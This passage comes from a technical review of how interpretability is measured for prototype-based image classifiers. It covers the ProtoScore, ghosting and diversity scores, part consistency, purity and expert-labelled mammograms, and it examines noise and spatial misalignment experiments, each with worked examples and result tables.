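Suppose we multiply an encoder's outputs and the prototypes by 0.1, and have the decoder and classifier first multiply their inputs by 10. The predictions, nearest prototypes and pictures stay the same, but all distances shrink to a tenth, so exp(−d) becomes exp(−0.1d). The next table shows the effect of this change and its reverse for the fifth MSP model on ECG200.

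| Score | As reported | Latent space × 0.1 | Latent space × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Continuity | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Confidence | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Contrastivity | 0.38 | 0.04 | 3.80 |
| Total of all nine | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A user would notice no difference if the space were shrunk or stretched, but both changes raise the model's ranking. Shrinking the space puts the model above three of the five MAP models, and stretching it puts the model above all five because contrastivity then far exceeds its supposed maximum of 1.

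Whether this affects the published results depends on the software. The ProtoScore paper describes no step that normalises the latent space. Obermair and colleagues gave their MAP encoder a normalised output, but Monke and colleagues don't mention one for their own MAP and MSP encoders. They do state that every score lies between 0 and 1, and no contrastivity value in their tables exceeds 0.70, so their code may scale the distances. If it does, the problem is in the printed formulas and not in the results. Another reason to normalise is that distances tend to grow with the number of dimensions, and the two methods use latent spaces of different sizes, with 20 dimensions for MAP and 4 for MSP on ECG200.

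The scale of the distances does not affect silhouettes or input completeness, because both compare one distance with another and the scale cancels out. Schlinge and colleagues avoid the problem differently in QuanProto, their library of 22 measures for part-prototype networks. They measure the distance between two prototypes as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

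Monke and colleagues rejected cosine measures because two points can lie in the same direction and still be far apart. The objection is reasonable for a network such as ProtoPNet, which matches patches by Euclidean distance. Two of its prototypes could point in the same direction but have different lengths and match different patches, and a cosine measure would treat them as identical. Dividing every Euclidean distance by the average distance between data points would keep such prototypes distinct and also correct for the overall scale of the space.

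### Counting prototypes

Compactness seems the easiest property to measure, since it only requires counting prototypes. ProtoScore's formula gives 0.79 for 4 prototypes, 0.49 for 10, and about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for ProtoPNet's 2,000. Monke and colleagues set the formula's constant to 0.08 so that 10 prototypes would get a middling score.

ProtoPool, with 202 prototypes, would score 0.0000001. It has a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but both scores round to zero. A model that distinguishes 200 bird species could not score noticeably better even with one prototype per species. The formula therefore suits the small sets it was made for, and the plain count is more informative for larger sets.

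Schlinge and colleagues count the prototypes in use and those that lie near the features extracted from a photograph. They also measure how sparse the classification layer is, meaning how few prototypes each class relies on, and compute the ratio of negative to positive weights, because reasoning from absent parts is harder to follow. Nauta and Seifert recommend separate counts for the global and the local explanation, and the same models can rank differently on the two.

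Counting prototypes doesn't measure whether they are clear, as Nauta and Seifert point out with the example of a prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. ProtoScore's formula would give a model with only that prototype a perfect 1.00 for compactness. A model with separate prototypes for suns and dogs would be easier to understand but would score 0.92.

The opposite fault is a long, repetitive explanation. Nauta and Seifert cite a finding that more than 200 prototypes in ProtoPNet are identical or look alike. Removing such duplicates would shorten the explanation without any loss to the user, so researchers have looked for ways to detect them.

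### Unused and duplicate prototypes

Gautam and colleagues introduced two such measures along with KMEx, a method that turns a trained classifier into a prototype model. KMEx keeps the encoder, uses k-means to find a few prototypes per class, and assigns each new image the class of its nearest prototype.

Their ghosting score is the share of prototypes that are never the most similar one for any training image. They compared four models on seven image datasets, with five training runs each, and adapted ProtoPNet to use prototypes of whole images. ProtoPNet's ghosting score ranged from 16% on sketches to 70% on photographs of celebrities. ProtoVAE had no ghosted prototypes on handwritten digits but 64% on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs. KMEx never had any, as expected, since k-means rarely leaves a cluster empty.

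Whether a ghosted prototype is useless depends on how the model makes predictions. KMEx uses only the nearest prototype, so one that is never nearest would have no effect. ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes, so one that always comes second can still change the prediction. The ghosting score therefore probably overstates how many of ProtoPNet's prototypes are useless. Removing the ghosted prototypes and checking whether any predictions change would show whether it does.

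The other measure concerns diversity. Gautam and colleagues compute each prototype's similarity to every prototype, including itself, and turn these similarities into probabilities with the softmax function. They then compute the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If a prototype resembles only itself, nearly all the probability falls on one entry and the entropy is close to 0. If it resembles every prototype equally, the entropy reaches its maximum, which they scale to 1. The score is the average entropy over all prototypes, so a low score means high diversity. KMEx scores 0.00 on six datasets and 0.03 on the celebrity photographs, ProtoVAE scores about 0.01 throughout, and ProtoPNet scores between 0.12 and 0.72.

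This measure has the same weakness as ProtoScore's exponentials when similarity is a negative distance, as it is in KMEx. Two prototypes at a distance of 1 score 0.84, which means nearly identical. If the latent space is stretched tenfold, the same two prototypes score less than 0.001. Gautam and colleagues also apply each model's own similarity function, because any common one would put some models at a disadvantage. They say that the score estimates how well a model satisfies its own definition of diversity. It can help compare two versions of one model, but it is much less meaningful for ranking different models.

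Gautam and colleagues therefore added an outside check, using the celebrity photographs' labels for 40 attributes. They counted how many of these attributes appear in the training images nearest to the prototypes. ProtoPNet's count reached 32 with 12 prototypes and did not rise with more. When they replaced any model's prototypes with k-means ones and left its encoder unchanged, the count kept rising as they added prototypes. ProtoPNet's latent space evidently held more variety than its own prototypes captured.

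Entropy can also mislead when it is computed for a single prototype. Schlinge and colleagues take a prototype's similarity scores for all test photographs, divide them by the highest score, sort them into ten bins and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. They regard low entropy as good, because a useful prototype should respond strongly to a few photographs and weakly to the rest. But a prototype that responds equally to every photograph, and so distinguishes nothing, has all its scores in one bin and gets an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

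#### Why prototypes collapse

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes duplicate prototypes to neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training. The usual training objective keeps improving as images of the same class become more alike in the latent space, so their vectors move towards a common average. Training also pulls the prototypes towards those vectors, so the prototypes become more alike too. In the limit, all ten prototypes of a species would be the same vector, and the matrix that holds them would have a rank (the number of independent directions among its columns) of 1.

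ProtoPNet's duplicate prototypes are consistent with this account, but they suggest at most a partial collapse. Rank is also a crude measure of collapse, because ten almost parallel vectors can still have rank 10.

Jia and colleagues prevent the collapse by forcing the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular to one another. No two prototypes can then coincide, but they can still match the same spot in an image. In their model, a basic match score is the squared dot product of the prototype and the vector of an image cell. For example, the perpendicular prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 on a cell with the vector (1, 1), so the user sees the same patch twice. Jia and colleagues therefore add a separate penalty for overlapping heat maps.

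Measuring where prototypes match comes closer to capturing what a user would call repetition, and it requires no labels. Schlinge and colleagues measure the distance, in cells, between the places where two prototypes best match the same photograph. A distance of zero suggests redundancy, but prototypes can also be redundant at a large distance, because one may match the left wing and another the same feather pattern on the right.

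#### Coverage of the parts

Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, bring in labelled bird parts to settle such cases. They show a ProtoPNet that spends six of a species' ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns and misses other parts of the body. To measure this, they assign a prototype to a part when its highlighted region covers more than 20% of that part. Two scores follow:

- Coverage combines the share of prototypes that match at least one part with the share of parts that at least one prototype matches. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value for either pulls it down.
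- Diversity is 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2. Redundancy is the overlap between the regions of prototypes assigned to the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts.

Their own model, DAPL, ties each of a species' prototypes to a different component of the network. The table gives their results on CUB.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
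| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes | 74.4% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| PixPNet, from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* | 76.7% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| DAPL, trained to avoid the background | 81.7% | 0.60 | 0.43 |

PixPNet has the highest diversity and the lowest coverage, so neither score can replace the other. ProtoPShare has good coverage but little diversity, which is consistent with prototypes that cover many parts but are concentrated on a few.

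A model can raise both scores by highlighting too much of the image, because the assignment rule measures how much of the part lies inside the highlighted region but not how much of the region lies outside the part. If a useless model's prototypes all highlighted the entire photograph, every prototype would match every part, and coverage would be 1.00. Redundancy would be at its maximum of 1, but imbalance would be 0, so diversity would be 0.50. This model would score better than every real model in the table on both measures. Giving all highlighted regions the same small size would prevent this, and Schlinge and colleagues come close to that by keeping only the top 5% of pixels.

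## Scores that use labelled object parts and expert annotations

Lin and Wright could measure coverage only because CUB already included labels for the birds' parts. A more basic test uses the same labels to count how often a prototype's best matches are on the same part, such as the head.

### Part consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned this count into two scores. They first work out which parts a prototype matches in a single photograph:

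1. They enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
2. They centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point, which covers about a tenth of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.
3. They check which of CUB's 15 labelled parts lie inside the box. Each label is a single point, called a keypoint.
4. They write the result as a vector of 15 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every part inside the box.

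The consistency score uses the average of these vectors over all test photographs of the prototype's own species. For each of the 15 parts, this average gives the share of photographs in which the part fell inside the box. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest share is at least 0.8, and the network's score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

Suppose a species has ten test photographs and the network has four prototypes for it:

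| Prototype | Part most often inside the box | Photographs | Largest average | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Crown | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Neck | Nape | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Wing | Left wing | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | No |
| Feet | Right leg | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | No |

The score is 50%. If the nape falls outside the box in one more photograph, the neck prototype drops to 7 of 10 and the score falls to 25%. The wing prototype fails by only one photograph, but it counts the same as the feet prototype, which rarely lands on the same part twice.

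The wing prototype may fail only because the birds face different ways. CUB's 15 parts include separate labels for left and right eyes, legs and wings, and Huang and colleagues use all 15, so a prototype that finds a wing every time can still fail. The test is easier for head prototypes because the crown, forehead, beak, throat and nape lie close together. One box often contains several of them, and only one has to reach 0.8.

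In Huang and colleagues' example, one prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo always lands on the head and has a largest average of 0.97. Another shifts between the wing, belly and feet. The paper gives its largest average as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another, but both values are too low to pass.

For the stability score, they add random noise to each test photograph, repeat the four steps and compare the new vector with the original. A photograph counts as stable only if all 15 entries stay the same. The score is the share of stable photographs for each prototype, averaged over all prototypes. They also tried adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to change the similarity map as much as possible, and report similar results.

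The score is sensitive to tiny shifts because the whole vector must stay the same. Suppose the box runs from pixel 64 to pixel 135 across the photograph and contains the crown, an eye and the beak, whose keypoint is at pixel 135. If the noise moves the highest point one pixel to the left, the box ends at pixel 134 and no longer contains the beak. One entry changes from 1 to 0, and the photograph counts as unstable, just as it would if the prototype had moved from the head to the tail. If this happens in three of ten photographs, the prototype has a stability of 0.7, even though it stayed on the head in all ten.

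The stability score can also err in the opposite direction. A prototype that always matches the background, such as the sky, would be perfectly stable because its vectors before and after the noise are both all zeros. Its largest average would also be 0, so it would not count as consistent. Stability should therefore be read together with consistency.

### The first benchmark

Huang and colleagues scored their own design and five existing ones on CUB, each with five different underlying networks. The table gives each design's range of scores across the five networks.

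| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have movable pieces | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet, which gives each species its own subspace of the latent space | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
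| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

Even in the best version of ProtoPNet, more than two thirds of the prototypes failed to stay on one part. The figures published until then showed well-chosen matches, so a reader would hardly have guessed this. The scores for ProtoTree and ProtoPool are harder to interpret because scoring uses photographs of a prototype's own species, and these two designs share prototypes among species. An evaluator must first decide which species each prototype belongs to.

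Huang and colleagues also report that both scores rise with accuracy, which would mean that designers need not choose between accuracy and high scores. They support this with three observations but give no correlation coefficient. Among designs that use the same underlying network, the more accurate ones generally score higher. ProtoPNet is better at recognising species for which a larger share of its prototypes are consistent. Its consistency also rises during training.

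The last observation is weak evidence, because most things about a network improve as it trains. The comparison between designs is stronger evidence, but newer designs may have improved accuracy and consistency for separate reasons. The pattern can reverse when only the underlying network changes. ProtoPNet is least accurate with ResNet152 and VGG19, at 78.0% each, but its consistency scores are highest with those two networks.

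A later experiment separates accuracy from these scores more clearly. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) introduced a network that gives each species five fixed, mutually perpendicular prototypes and makes all prototypes compete for each cell of the feature map. When they removed both this competition and the step that ties each prototype to its single best cell, accuracy on CUB fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Two networks can thus be almost equally accurate but differ a good deal in how reliably their prototypes stay on a part. This supports using the scores, which would be redundant if accuracy predicted them.

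### The scores as a target for new models

Researchers still use the protocol. *Tell me why* (2025) adapted both scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with precise part labels, and the QuanProto library of Schlinge and colleagues includes an altered version of the consistency score. Most papers stay with CUB, where they can set new results beside old ones:

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
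|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| TesNet | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| Post-hoc part-prototype network | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second for both consistency and stability. They reuse Huang and colleagues' results for ResNet152 in their table but leave out TesNet and Huang and colleagues' own design. They also leave out the network from *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024), which splits the final layer of an already trained classifier into prototypes. With these three methods included, OPAL ranks fourth for consistency and third for stability.

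Tan and colleagues were also selective. They report that their method is more consistent than earlier designs with four of the five underlying networks, but they compare it with a simplified version of Huang and colleagues' design. The complete version is more consistent than Tan and colleagues' method with all five networks, though less stable with four of them.

The rows above also use different underlying networks. OPAL's accuracy in this experiment comes from its version built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network than ResNet152. Changing the network alone can double ProtoPNet's consistency, so a gap of a few points between rows is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

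LucidPPN is trained with masks from PDiscoNet, a separate model that divides objects into parts, so that its prototypes align with those parts (*LucidPPN*, 2024). Carretero and colleagues suggest that this partly explains LucidPPN's high consistency score. Using the masks is a legitimate way to build a better model, but the score then depends on how well PDiscoNet finds parts as well as how well LucidPPN learns prototypes.

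In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) tune their models jointly for accuracy and measures of interpretability. Once researchers use a score to choose designs or settings, a high value is weaker evidence of good explanations, because some ways of raising the score don't help the user. If all ten prototypes for every species matched the crown of the head, the network would have a consistency of 100%, but its users would see the same patch ten times. Enlarging the box would also raise consistency. A model tuned on one measure therefore needs testing on others that weren't used to design it, such as Lin and Wright's coverage.

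Agreement with labelled parts can also be measured without a box or a threshold. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides birds into parts without using the part labels, then compares its division with the 15 keypoints using two measures. Normalised mutual information shows how much the discovered part reveals about the labelled one, with 100 for a perfect match. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of keypoints that both divisions put together or both keep apart, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Over three training runs, the finer of the paper's two divisions scored 68.5 on the first measure and 50.9 on the second. The correction for chance is valuable because Huang and colleagues' table has no row for boxes placed at random on the bird, so it doesn't show how far a consistency of 15% is above chance.

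### Purity and inverse purity

In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced purity, a measure without a pass mark. For each prototype, they take the ten photographs with the highest similarity and cut out the best-matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each. They count how many of the ten patches contain the centre of each labelled part, then divide the highest count by ten. If the wing has the highest count, at eight patches, the prototype's purity is 0.8. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, explain that they count left and right versions of a part as the same part. The patch has a fifth of the area of Huang and colleagues' box, so it is less likely to contain a part's centre by chance.

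| Model | Underlying network | Mean purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.92 |

These purity scores are for training photographs, and scores for test photographs differ by at most 0.02. PIP-Net scored 0.92 with ConvNeXt, a network that none of the other methods used. With the same network, PIP-Net scored 0.63 and ProtoPNet 0.44. Switching to ConvNeXt raised PIP-Net's purity by 0.29, which is more than its 0.19 lead over ProtoPNet. The ConvNeXt version reached 0.61 before it had seen any species labels.

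Purity and part consistency can rank the same designs differently. ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet with all five underlying networks in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but less pure here. This may be because consistency uses photographs of one species, whereas purity uses a prototype's ten best matches, which can come from quite different birds when several species share the prototype.

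Looking at only the ten best matches can also hide that a prototype responds to both suns and dogs. If all ten are suns, its purity is a perfect 1. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues avoided this on PartImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with outlined parts, by counting every patch in which a prototype was clearly present. PIP-Net's purity there was 92%. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024), which learns prototypes for the branches of an evolutionary tree, made the test stricter by taking the ten best photographs from every species on the branch, so that a prototype has to find the same part in all of them. Mean purity was 0.68, and 0.72 when training discouraged prototypes from fitting only some of the species.

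Ten matches can also be too many for measuring purity. CUB has few photographs per species, and some PIP-Net prototypes have fewer than ten good matches. Poorer matches then fill the remaining places and can lower the purity score of a clear prototype.

*ProtoQuant* (2026) still follows the PIP-Net protocol, but results from different papers are not always comparable. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that splits a prototype in two when it mixes different object parts, such as heads and wings. Splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. The method was applied to PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, for which the original PIP-Net paper reports a purity of 0.92. The two papers' figures for the same design therefore differ by 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 gained by splitting.

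Purity also doesn't penalise repetition, since ten prototypes that all show heads can each have a purity of 1. Nauta and Seifert therefore propose adding a second measure, inverse purity, from work on clusters of time series. It is high when all the patches that show a given part belong to the same prototype. The ten head prototypes would have low inverse purity because the head patches are spread across them. ProtoPNet would score low on inverse purity across the whole of CUB by design, because it gives each of CUB's 200 species its own prototypes even where the birds' heads look alike. Whether that is a fault depends on the user, who may prefer to see a head from the species in question.

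### Expert labels on mammograms

Birds are an easy test case because people can see without training whether a patch shows a wing. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to breast X-rays. Its framework, PEF-Coh, has one measure of compactness and six of coherence with expert knowledge.

Pathak and colleagues used CBIS-DDSM, a public set of 3,103 mammograms in which abnormalities are labelled as masses or calcifications (calcium deposits) and described in radiologists' standard vocabulary, such as "oval" and "circumscribed" for a mass. Combinations of these labels give 132 categories. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching patches from the training images and checked whether each contained the centre of an abnormality. A prototype counts as relevant if at least one of the ten patches contains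 one, and it takes the category that appears most often.

They trained three models three times each: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Definition | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | number of prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevance | share of prototypes that are relevant | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
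| Specialization | purity of relevant prototypes, for mass or calcification | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Uniqueness | different categories per relevant prototype | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage | share of the 132 categories with a prototype | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Class-specific | share of relevant prototypes that count most towards the right diagnosis for their category | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Localization | overlap of the top prototype's patch with the abnormality | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

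A prototype needs only one hit among its ten patches to count as relevant, and about two thirds of the prototypes fail even this lenient test. The relevant ones are not very specialized either. A specialization of 0.37 means that, on average, fewer than four of a prototype's ten patches show its main type of abnormality, although there are only two types. Pathak and colleagues found prototypes of normal tissue and of the black background, and several of the chest muscle at the edge of the image.

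They conclude that most of the relevant prototypes belong to the correct class. With only two classes, benign and malignant, random assignment would get about half of them right, so ProtoPNet's score of 0.52 is barely better than chance. PIP-Net's 0.65 is better but is based on few prototypes.

Pathak and colleagues point out that uniqueness and coverage make sense only together. In one run, PIP-Net had 16 relevant prototypes in 10 categories, which gives a uniqueness of 0.63 but covers only 8% of the categories. A model with a single relevant prototype would have a uniqueness of 1. Coverage instead favours models with many prototypes, because adding a prototype never lowers it. The PIP-Net run used 48 prototypes, so it could have covered at most 36% of the categories, even if each had covered a different one.

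The three models nevertheless classify almost as well as ordinary networks. Their AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 75% to 79%, against 76% to 80% for three models without prototypes. A hospital could not tell from these figures alone that most of the prototypes show no abnormality. However, the prototypes' low relevance may accurately reflect how the models work. If a model uses the chest muscle, a prototype of the chest muscle explains it correctly, and the model itself needs to be fixed.

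### Features that nobody labelled

All these measures count a prototype as meaningful only if it matches something the annotators labelled, so they miss the unlabelled colours and textures that Nauta and Seifert warn about. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues suggest that some PIP-Net prototypes may have low purity because they represent "anything bright blue", human skin or tree leaves. Suppose the ten best matches for a bright blue prototype fall on four wings, three backs and three crowns. Its purity would be 0.4, worse than ProtoPNet's average, even though people could easily see that the patches are all bright blue.

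The measures can also rate a prototype too highly. A prototype that lands on the head in every photograph passes, but the label "head" does not show whether the network responds to the red crown, the shape of the beak or the stripe through the eye.

More labels would help with the first problem. CUB's attribute labels include colours, so researchers could check whether a prototype's best matches share a colour when they don't share a part. But no set of labels will cover everything a network might pick up, so a low score is a reason to look at the prototype. People can do that quickly because they only need to look at the low-scoring prototypes, not all 2,000.

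The usual reply to the objection is that annotations are more practical than user studies. Nauta and Seifert consider annotated data more accessible and easier to scale, and Huang and colleagues add that studies with people are laborious and hard to reproduce. This is true for CUB, because the annotators did their work once and researchers can now score a new model without recruiting anyone. The scores are also repeatable, in that the same model and code give the same number, although the figures for PIP-Net differ between papers.

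The argument for these scores is much weaker where no labels exist. Carretero and colleagues tested accuracy on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but could measure consistency and stability only on the birds. *ProtoMask* (2025) likewise restricts one of its evaluations to CUB because its other datasets lack part labels and object masks. Pathak and colleagues trained on three mammogram datasets but could apply PEF-Coh to only one. For a new medical task, specialists would first have to mark and describe the abnormalities, which could easily take longer than looking through a few hundred prototypes. Most evidence from these scores therefore comes from one dataset of birds, and nobody knows how far it applies to other subjects.

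## Experiments that alter the image

Part labels show where a prototype's box lands, but not whether the pixels inside the box produced the match. To test this, researchers change some pixels and recompute the similarity scores. If an explanation is correct, changing the highlighted pixels should affect the scores, and changing other pixels should not. If the explanation has continuity, it should stay almost the same after a change too small for people to notice.

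### Faint noise and JPEG compression

A "this looks like that" explanation helps a user only if the network's similarity scores match what the user sees as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) split this into two conditions. Patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people should get similar scores. They found counterexamples to both in ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

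The noise experiment started with correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a bird's head, and added noise that changed no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The network still predicted the right species, but in one photograph the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than its original match to the head.

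To see how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 as the underlying network and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is generous because moving a single prototype is enough, even if its new place isn't absurd. Training the networks on noisy images cut the rates to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

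The other experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, a difference that might arise when a dataset combines several sources. The table gives the range of accuracy across three underlying networks.

| Training photographs | Test photographs compressed for the same 100 species | Original test photographs |
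|---|---|---|
| None compressed | – | 75.8–79.6% |
| 100 species compressed | 80.2–82.1% | 44.8–49.6% |
| Every photograph compressed half the time | 74.6–76.6% | 76.3–77.7% |

The networks in the second row had learned to use compression as a clue because it rules out half the species. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced a compressed photograph with the original, the top-scoring prototypes' scores fell sharply and other prototypes overtook them. A user would see two patches of plumage side by side and no sign that compression mattered. The explanation therefore fails on correctness as well as continuity.

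The changed scores are reported only for selected examples, with no average over the test set. The accuracies cover the whole test set, and they are enough to show that the networks relied on something the pictures don't convey.

Compressing every training photograph half the time largely removed the problem, though some prototype scores still shifted. Hoffmann and colleagues say that such remedies reduce accuracy. Training on noise plainly does, but here the loss was small. Accuracy on the original test set changed by +0.6, −1.9 and −0.1 points compared with training on uncompressed photographs. The networks lost five to seven points on the partly compressed test set, but only because they could no longer use compression to identify the class.

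Prototypes of whole examples have the same weakness. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested Li and colleagues' digit classifier. An image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. After they altered the image, its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, yet the network still labelled it a 2. The label can stay the same because it depends on a weighted sum of the distances to all the prototypes, whereas a person is likely to look at the nearest one.

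Crafted noise is a worst case, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that its effect is not very surprising, since neural networks in general are vulnerable to it. Ordinary changes affect some models more than others. Nauta and Seifert report that when Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped or rotated a photograph, ProtoPNet matched different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree followed the same path. PIP-Net's training encourages continuity by rewarding the network for giving two altered versions of a photograph the same prototype scores. The stability score of Huang and colleagues also uses noise, but it records only whether the labelled parts inside the box change.

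### Pixels outside the box

Hoffmann and colleagues added their noise to the patches involved in the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the highlighted box. Those changes shouldn't affect the match, and when they do, Sacha and colleagues call it spatial misalignment.

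Misalignment arises from how convolutional networks are built. Each layer computes a cell from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 by 3 cells. Two layers draw on 5 by 5 cells and three draw on 7 by 7, and layers that shrink the grid widen the area faster. The area of the photograph that can influence a cell is the cell's receptive field. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that in a deep network, each of the 49 cells that ProtoPNet compares with its prototypes may depend on the entire photograph. Enlarging the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but doesn't use it to draw the box.

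#### Three measures of misalignment

For each test photograph, Sacha and colleagues take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10% of values in its enlarged similarity map. An algorithm then searches for changes outside the box that lower the prototype's score, while every pixel inside stays the same. They compare the results before and after with three formulas, each averaged over the test photographs:

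- location change = 1 − (area that the old and new boxes share) / (area that they cover together)
- activation change = (old score − new score) / old score
- rank change = the number of prototypes of other species that score higher than this one after the alteration, minus the number that did so before

Suppose the box around a woodpecker's head measures 60 by 60 pixels and moves 20 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 40 × 60 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the location change is 1 − 2,400/4,800 = 50%. If the prototype's score falls from 4.61 to 3.46, the activation change is 25%. If no prototype of another species scored higher than this one before the change and 12 do afterwards, the rank change is 12.

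Sacha and colleagues applied the benchmark to four designs on CUB, all with ResNet-34, and averaged the results over three training runs. Each cell of the table lists the result for the standard model first, then the result for the best version after their repair training.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
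|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

Changing pixels that the explanation leaves out weakens standard ProtoPNet's best match by almost a quarter. ProtoPool's box moves the most, even though its score is meant to favour prototypes that match one narrow spot. The changes also reduce accuracy, by 12 percentage points for ProtoTree, although the search for pixel changes targets a single prototype.

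The measures are less suited to comparing designs. Activation change depends on the formula that turns distance into similarity. If the alteration raises the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.05, ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity falls from 4.61 to 3.04, a drop of 34%. ProtoTree's similarity, exp(−d²), falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop of only 4%. ProtoTree's low activation change may therefore result more from its formula than from better alignment. Rank change depends on how many prototypes could overtake the original one, about 2,000 in ProtoPNet but only about 200 in ProtoPool. Location change is the safest of the three for comparing designs because it depends on neither the formula nor the number of prototypes.

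TesNet does best on all three measures. Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the special terms in its training objective and got similar results. They therefore attribute its robustness to its similarity function, which projects image vectors onto the prototypes instead of measuring distance. They also tested ProtoPNet with VGG16, a network with a narrower receptive field. The activation change was 7.0% instead of 23.7%, which is consistent with the receptive field causing the misalignment.

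#### How far training repairs it

To fix this, Sacha and colleagues run each training photograph through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's box masked, and penalize differences between the two similarity maps. The second run lengthens training by about 40%. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise, so that the network learns to work without the covered areas.

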